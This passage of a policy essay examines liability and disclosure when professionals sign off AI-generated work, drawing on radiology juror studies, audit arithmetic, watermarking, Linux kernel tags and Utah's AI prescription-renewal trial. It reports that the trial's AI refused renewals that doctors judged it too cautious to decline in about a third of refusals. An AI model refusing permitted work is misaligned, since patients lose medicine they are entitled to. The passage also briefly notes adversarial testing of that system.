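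A radiologist may therefore benefit from evidence of the AI's mistakes, and a hospital that hides the AI's use deprives them of that defense. But a record of the AI's warnings would hurt a radiologist who had overruled a correct one, so signers won't always want a complete record.

The way a radiologist used the AI also affected how mock jurors judged him. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* presented a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. Nearly 75% of mock jurors thought the radiologist had failed in his duty of care when he read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when he read it both before and after and still missed the bleed. To rely on this in a real trial, a radiologist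 would need a record of the first reading.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites American experiments in which jurors were more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI advice. A doctor worried about lawsuits might therefore approve a recommendation she doubts, which liability for signers should discourage.

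### Is it enough to hold the signer liable?

An advantage of making the signer fully liable is that nobody has to trace the error. In *State v. Smith*, the court could remove the false citations and refer the lawyer for discipline without knowing whether AI was involved. The signer is also usually the last person who can stop a bad document. The rule is easy to understand before anything goes wrong, and it gives the signer a reason to check the work, as it does for De Chiara and colleagues' engineer, who will have to pay for errors.

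An employer can also make checking harder by giving the person who signs off too much other work. If that raises the cost of a check from 0.2 to more than 1.07, then with the same numbers and *p* at 50%, he would do better to skip it, even though he is still fully liable. Greater liability might make him resume checking or refuse the job, but it would not give him more time.

The radiology results raise the same problem. Michael Bernstein, who worked on the experiments with Grayson Baird and their team at Brown, told AJMC (2026) that reading a scan twice takes longer but reduces liability when the radiologist misses something. A practice that pays for only one reading saves time, but jurors will judge the radiologist who signed more harshly for a missed finding.

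Htin calls the person in this position a "liability sponge," much like Elish's moral crumple zone. One of his examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had failed to classify her correctly, and the safety driver had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family. Htin argues that companies deploying AI should have a duty to design work that people can realistically supervise, and that developers should have to show their systems are robust.

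A signer's duty to verify AI work is reasonable when the signer can check the work and has time to do so. A doctor can look up a vaccination date, and a lawyer can read a case. Htin goes too far in suggesting that the burden of verification approaches infinity when an AI detects patterns people can't see, though that may be true of some tumor scans.

Vicarious liability is a good reply to the complaint that signers protect their employers, because a hospital that pays for its doctors' mistakes has a reason to give them time to review what they sign. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how many patients sue. Suppose a hospital sends 100,000 AI-drafted messages a year, and a proper review would take three more minutes for each. The extra time comes to 5,000 hours, or \$750,000 at \$150 an hour. If skipping the review leads to four successful claims of \$200,000 each, the hospital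 loses \$800,000, so paying for the review would save it \$50,000. If two of the four patients never discover what went wrong, the hospital loses only \$400,000 and saves \$350,000 by rushing its doctors.

Professional discipline doesn't pass to the employer in this way. A medical board can suspend the doctor's license, but it usually has no power over a manager who set the quota but has no medical license. Even in a lawsuit, a hospital that has hidden its use of AI can present the error as one doctor's lapse, and the patient's lawyer may never ask how many drafts the doctor had to approve that day.

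Full liability for the signer therefore suits a lawyer with her own practice, who chooses the tool, sets her own hours and keeps the fee, but it suits an employed doctor much less well. The doctor should still be liable for a message she could have checked, but the hospital should be liable for the pace it set and the vendor for a defect in its software. A patient can hold the hospital or vendor liable only if she can find out that AI was used.

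## Making honest sign-off cheaper than concealment

Discovering AI use often depends on the signer admitting it. In the hide-or-disclose calculation, a signer who would lose 10 by disclosing and 40 if caught hiding, with nothing extra to gain from hiding, had the same expected loss either way at a 25% chance of exposure. An institution that wants more disclosure can reduce the penalty for disclosing, increase the loss from exposure or make exposure more likely.

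| Disclosure penalty | Exposure loss | Disclosing pays if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 25% |
| 10 | 200 | 5% |
| 2 | 40 | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 1% |

Raising the exposure loss to 200 is easy to legislate but dangerous for innocent people. An author whom a detector wrongly flags could lose 200, and so could someone who didn't know that her word processor used AI. An institution could limit this harm by reserving the full penalty for people who deny using AI when asked, and letting everyone else correct the record at a small loss.

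Cutting the disclosure penalty to 2 lowers the threshold just as far without that danger, but an institution controls only part of the penalty. A journal can hide the AI statement from referees until they have finished their reviews, and a court can promise not to hold a declaration against anyone, but neither can stop a client from thinking less of the signer.

### Auditing a few documents

Suppose an institution audits 2% of documents, and each audit has a 50% chance of detecting hidden AI use. A document with hidden AI use then has a 1% chance of exposure, which just reaches the lowest threshold in the table. Over a hundred such documents, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

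That 63% deters less than it seems to, because an honest signer takes the disclosure penalty every time. Over a hundred documents, she loses 1,000 if she discloses the AI's work, at 10 per document, but only 40 on average if she hides it in all of them, because she can expect to be caught once.

Suppose auditors respond to the first detection by checking all her other documents. If they detect the AI in half of them and she loses 40 for each, her total loss is about 2,000. Multiplying by the 63% chance of a first detection gives an expected loss of about 1,270, so she would do better to disclose. The institution still audits only 2% of most people's work. The weakness is that a method of hiding AI that gets past one audit will probably get past the others.

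If each audit took half an hour and auditors were paid \$150 an hour, auditing 2% of 100,000 documents would cost \$150,000, or \$1.50 per document. Utah has agreed on a higher review rate for Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) provides for doctors to review 5% to 10% of renewals each month once the trial is well under way. The doctors look for bad decisions, not hidden AI, but the cost per document can be calculated the same way.

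Auditors looking for hidden AI also need better evidence than the finished text and a detector's score.

### Records that the software keeps

A provenance record is a stored account of which system produced what, and what a person then changed or checked. A useful one would contain:

- the name of the AI system, its provider, the model version and the time
- the draft as the signer first saw it
- what she changed, and which source documents she opened
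- the exact version she approved

The EU's code of practice recommends that providers attach the details in the first item to AI output where technically feasible, according to PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). The other three items help establish who made an error and whether anyone could have caught it. Utah's agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision point in its system and report monthly how often doctors agreed with the AI.

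Good records make hidden AI use more likely to be exposed. They also protect people who used no AI, because an author with a full version history can answer a false accusation. This makes it easier to justify a heavy penalty for those caught hiding AI use.

Storage is cheap, but a log of prompts about patients is in effect a second medical file that somebody could steal. A hospital can reduce this risk by keeping the text in the medical record and putting only a digital fingerprint in the log, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters a word.

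Logging AI use also raises a problem of privilege for lawyers. American law generally protects a lawyer's confidential advice and case preparation from the other side, and her prompts may show which arguments she thinks are weak. If opponents could demand the log, she would have a reason to use a chatbot on her own phone instead. To avoid this, a court could ask only which authorities she opened, when she opened them, and which file she approved. If the two sides disagreed about the prompts, a judge could read them privately.

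Employees may object to surveillance. A log that records whether a doctor opened the vaccination record can also record how many seconds she spent on each message, and a manager could use that to demand a faster pace. The doctor could respond by leaving messages open while she did something else. Restricting the times to auditors would help, provided the staff believed that managers would not see them.

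The most serious objection is that the organization keeping the log may have something to hide. An outside body could hold copies of the fingerprints so that the hospital couldn't rewrite an entry unnoticed, but that wouldn't help with entries the hospital never made.

### Marks that the provider adds

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI, rather than the signer, to mark the AI's output in a way that software can detect. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), providers of systems on the market before August 2, 2026, had until December 2 to comply.

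Under the code of practice, most output should carry at least two kinds of mark, such as digitally signed metadata attached to the file and a watermark hidden in the content. Plain text can't carry metadata, so one mark is enough for it. When a signer copies a chatbot's paragraph into an email, the copied text will therefore carry at most a watermark.

One common kind of text watermark slightly changes the model's choice of words. At each step, a secret rule divides the vocabulary in half, and the model favors one half. People writing without AI would choose from the favored half about 50% of the time. Suppose the model does so 70% of the time:

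| Text | Favored words | Expected without AI | Share of human texts that score as high by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, unedited | 140 | 100 | almost none |
| 200 words, half rewritten by a person | 120 | 100 | about 0.3% |
| 40 words, unedited | 28 | 20 | nearly 1% |

The watermark in a long text can survive a fair amount of editing, but a short reply to a patient contains little evidence of AI use even before anyone edits it. Real watermarks vary in strength, so these figures only illustrate the problem.

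Under the code, marks should survive translation, copying and modification, but PLMJ reports that signatories test them against their own benchmarks until the EU recognizes common ones. The code also treats watermark detection in free-form text as less reliable and restricts it to specialists. A provider can also log its output and compare a suspicious text with the log, though this somewhat reduces users' privacy.

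The European Commission's final guidelines exempt translations, source code and short outputs from marking, according to Reed Smith. A brief message to a patient may therefore have no mark, and AI-written software needs none. People can also run a freely available model on their own computers and produce output without a watermark.

Even a perfect watermark would show only that AI produced the text. It would remain if an editor verified every fact and changed nothing, but it might disappear if the editor reworded every sentence without checking anything. Watermarks can help auditors find undeclared AI use, but institutions that treated them as a sign of carelessness would encourage people to paraphrase instead of check.

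### Saying who checked which claim

In *When disclosure rules are not enough*, Mirończuk (2026) proposes judging researchers by what they can explain. He defines authorial warrant as a contributor's capacity to understand, justify and defend the specific claims in their contribution. A researcher who asks AI for a list of possible references can keep this capacity by assessing each one herself. If she uses the list to decide which studies count, the AI has shaped her judgment, and she needs to be able to defend the selection without giving the model's output as the reason.

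A conventional disclosure such as "I used model X to suggest citations" doesn't show whether the author can vouch for them. Mirończuk would have journals that already ask authors to declare responsibility for their work also ask them to confirm that they followed sound checking practices, instead of just listing their tools. He does not want to add another compulsory form.

A statement naming who verified each central claim would go further than his proposal. It might read: "Ana Costa recalculated the doses from the original trial data. Nobody has compared the AI's summary of earlier research with the papers." A referee could then ask Costa to explain her calculation and would know to read the summary with care. If Costa had never done the calculation, she would be more likely to be caught, and she would lose more because she could hardly claim to have misunderstood the form.

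It might also reduce the disclosure penalty. Mirończuk cites an experiment by Niszczota and Conway in which 402 Americans trusted a researcher less for delegating work to a language model than to a PhD student. The participants learned nothing about how the researcher had checked the results. Telling them might have helped, but Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when a notice mentioned human review. An experiment comparing "a human reviewed this" with a statement like Costa's would show whether the detail matters.

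The statement takes only minutes to write if the checks were done, and most of the work is in the checking. Mirończuk concedes that an author who would lie about using AI could also lie about checking it, and that nobody has tested his proposals. Authors could also copy standard wording from one another, as they did at ICLR, although a sentence that names a person and a particular calculation is harder to copy. Mirończuk suggests questioning contributors in person, without AI help, which would suit a doctoral examination better than a journal with thousands of submissions.

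His approach also requires less of each author than medical journals do. A statistician would need to defend only the statistics, whereas the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors holds every author accountable for the whole paper. The narrower duty is more realistic for a paper with nine authors, as long as someone is accountable for each part.

### Separate lines for the tool and the signer

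Every change to the Linux kernel, which runs most web servers and all Android phones, includes a "Signed-off-by" line in which a contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code. Under the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, only a human may add this line, and that person must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" line records the AI's help.

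The second line used to name the AI tool and the model version. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled the reasons on the developers' mailing list. Developers could find the changes a model had affected if a court ruling went against it on copyright, or if it tended to introduce a certain kind of security flaw. Another developer, Christian Brauner, objected that the names gave AI companies free advertising in the project's permanent history. He wrote a patch that reduced the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", and the current rules use that wording.

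Brauner's change may make the line more acceptable. When Corbet circulated the patch, he wrote that at least one maintainer had been removing these lines before accepting code. But without the version, nobody can use the line to trace a mistake that one model repeats in code signed by many people. The EU's marking rules won't help with this, because they exempt source code. One developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, suggested adding what the AI had done, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]", so that reviewers would at least know where to look.

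Adding the line takes a few seconds, and the AI tool can do it, but most contributors who use AI don't seem to bother. Corbet counted 706 changes with the line in an early version of release 7.2, about 5% of the total. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) cites an estimate that coding agents had reached close to 30% adoption on the code-sharing site GitHub in early 2026. If AI were used in a similar share of kernel changes, only about one AI-assisted change in six would have the line. But kernel developers may use AI less than others do, and Corbet asked what the real figure was.

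The developers' argument about enforcement resembles the hide-or-disclose calculation. Vlastimil Babka, who thinks the chance of exposure is close to zero, wrote that a contributor can deny using AI, so the rule penalizes those who disclose and "obviously they won't". Pinchart (2026) replied that maintainers who suspect deceit will trust the contributor less and may reject later work, a loss Pinchart considers large. This argument works best for regular contributors, who will need the maintainers' trust again, because someone who submits a single patch has much less to lose.

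The disclosure penalty may be small in software, as the Microsoft experiment suggested. Kernel maintainers may react differently, since many are tired of careless AI-generated patches. In July, one developer proposed dropping the line and requiring contributors to understand exactly what their patch does and why. This requirement is close to Mirończuk's idea of authorial warrant, and a maintainer can test whether a contributor meets it by asking a question.

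Other projects have made different choices. Hora and colleagues classified 281 AI policies from open-source projects and organizations, and found that 48.8% require disclosure and 43.4% hold the human contributor accountable, but the projects don't agree on what to disclose. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers, requires disclosure but forbids lines crediting AI in the code's history, according to a message in the kernel discussion. This tells reviewers that AI was used without advertising the tool, but people can't later use such lines to search the history for a model's mistakes.

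*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes a more useful form of disclosure, used by a project called picoclaw. Contributors state whether AI wrote the code and they reviewed it, AI wrote a draft that they changed significantly, or a person led the work. A hospital could adapt these categories for messages to patients. Patients would learn who wrote the text and what the signer had done to it, but they would still have to take the signer's word for the review.

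### Utah's trial without a doctor's review

If a signer adds nothing to the work, an institution could stop requiring a signature. Utah is testing this with prescription renewals. State and federal law normally reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah has waived its own rules for Doctronic, and the US Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

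Doctronic's AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed the medicine. The original list of eligible medicines had 192 entries and excluded controlled substances. The patient proves her identity, photographs the label and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. The AI then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. Medical Economics (2026) gives the price as \$4 per renewal.

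Under the agreement, human review shrinks in three phases. Doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal afterwards. After that, they review only the monthly sample of 5% to 10%. The company's description is looser, with a 10% sample in the second phase and random sampling in the third, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Checking every renewal in the second phase would find about ten times as many errors as checking a tenth of them.

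Under the agreement, a doctor or other professional working for Doctronic can still be the "named prescriber", and the state promises not to discipline that person merely for lending their name, as long as they don't deal with the patient. The state is permitting nominal sign-off. This misleads fewer people than hiding the AI's role would, because Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI and pharmacists that the AI issued the renewal. But someone who later sees only the prescriber's name could think a doctor had made the decision.

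Harmed patients keep every legal remedy they would otherwise have against Doctronic. The company says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says in the law school's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't settled who is liable for errors like these, mostly because nobody has asked them to. Utah has since had the trial's terms and conditions updated to clarify liability, according to *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for its medical licensing board.

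### What the trial has found so far

In August 2026, the trial was still in its first phase, so a doctor authorized every renewal. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

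The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI. That review could raise the figure but not lower it, and some of the renewals the first doctor approved might not have passed a second review. If the remaining 3% stayed the same once advance checks stopped, neither doctor would have approved about 30 of every 1,000 renewals on the information available, and a 10% sample would include about three of those.

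All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and reviewers can agree with an AI's recommendation out of automation bias as well as good judgment. Planting errors in some of the recommendations would help distinguish the two. The state has started an independent evaluation.

The AI declined to renew in 28% of cases. Doctors thought it was too cautious in 31% of these, and one of Doctronic's founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients who need their medicine, but the company charges per renewal, so someone independent should check the effect on errors.

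After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to fool the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

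### Should AI have its own authority?

Supporters of direct authorization start from the shortage of doctors. Doctronic's proposal points out that all but five Utah counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county, and that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the trial's safeguards as meaningful. Supporters argue that where doctors already sign without looking, letting the AI authorize renewals itself would lose little safety and free doctors' time for patients who need them.

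It would also remove a reason to conceal AI use, because a company that can lawfully issue a renewal under its own name gains nothing by passing it off as a doctor's work. The company's mistakes would be recorded under one name, so a regulator could see a pattern instead of isolated lapses by a hundred doctors. The state can end Doctronic's agreement at any time, which would stop a faulty system everywhere at once. De Chiara and colleagues' model also supports making the developer liable when an AI is so reliable that users needn't check it, though Utah hasn't yet shown that Doctronic's AI is that reliable.

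The American Medical Association opposes clinical decisions made without appropriate oversight by a doctor. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that medicine requires "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as an answer. When renewing a prescription, a doctor may notice that the patient no longer needs the drug or has stopped coming for blood tests. The AI asks about such things but depends heavily on what the patient tells it.

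Critics also object to how the state made the decision. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the trial to be suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, pointing out that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That answer was good for the first phase but won't apply in the third.

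Mello warns that a limited approval can quickly lead to much wider use than anyone intended. By October, Utah's trials also included Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Legion renews some psychiatric medicines, and doctors must agree with more than 98% of its decisions in the first phase and more than 99% in the second, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's agreement lists agreement with doctors as a benchmark but sets no minimum, and its 91% agreement rate for recommended renewals would fall short of both Legion thresholds.

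Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Utah had in effect given a medical license to something that isn't human. He and other experts don't oppose AI prescribing but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. One long-term model Utah is considering would take a similar approach, with a federal evaluation, a supervised "digital residency" and continuing enforcement by the licensing division.

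The case for authorization also depends on the medicine. Suppose 3% of the AI's renewals are faulty and reviewing doctors catch a third of those, about the rate at which doctors corrected the faulty drafts in Biro's simulation. At three minutes per review, doctors would spend five hours reviewing 100 renewals to stop one faulty one. Doctronic's original list includes both vitamin E and apixaban, a blood thinner that prevents strokes. Stopping one faulty renewal of vitamin E doesn't justify five hours of a doctor's time, but a mistake with apixaban can cause a stroke or a serious bleed. Utah could let the AI renew vitamin E under the company's name alone and keep a doctor's signature for apixaban, provided the doctor opens the patient's record.
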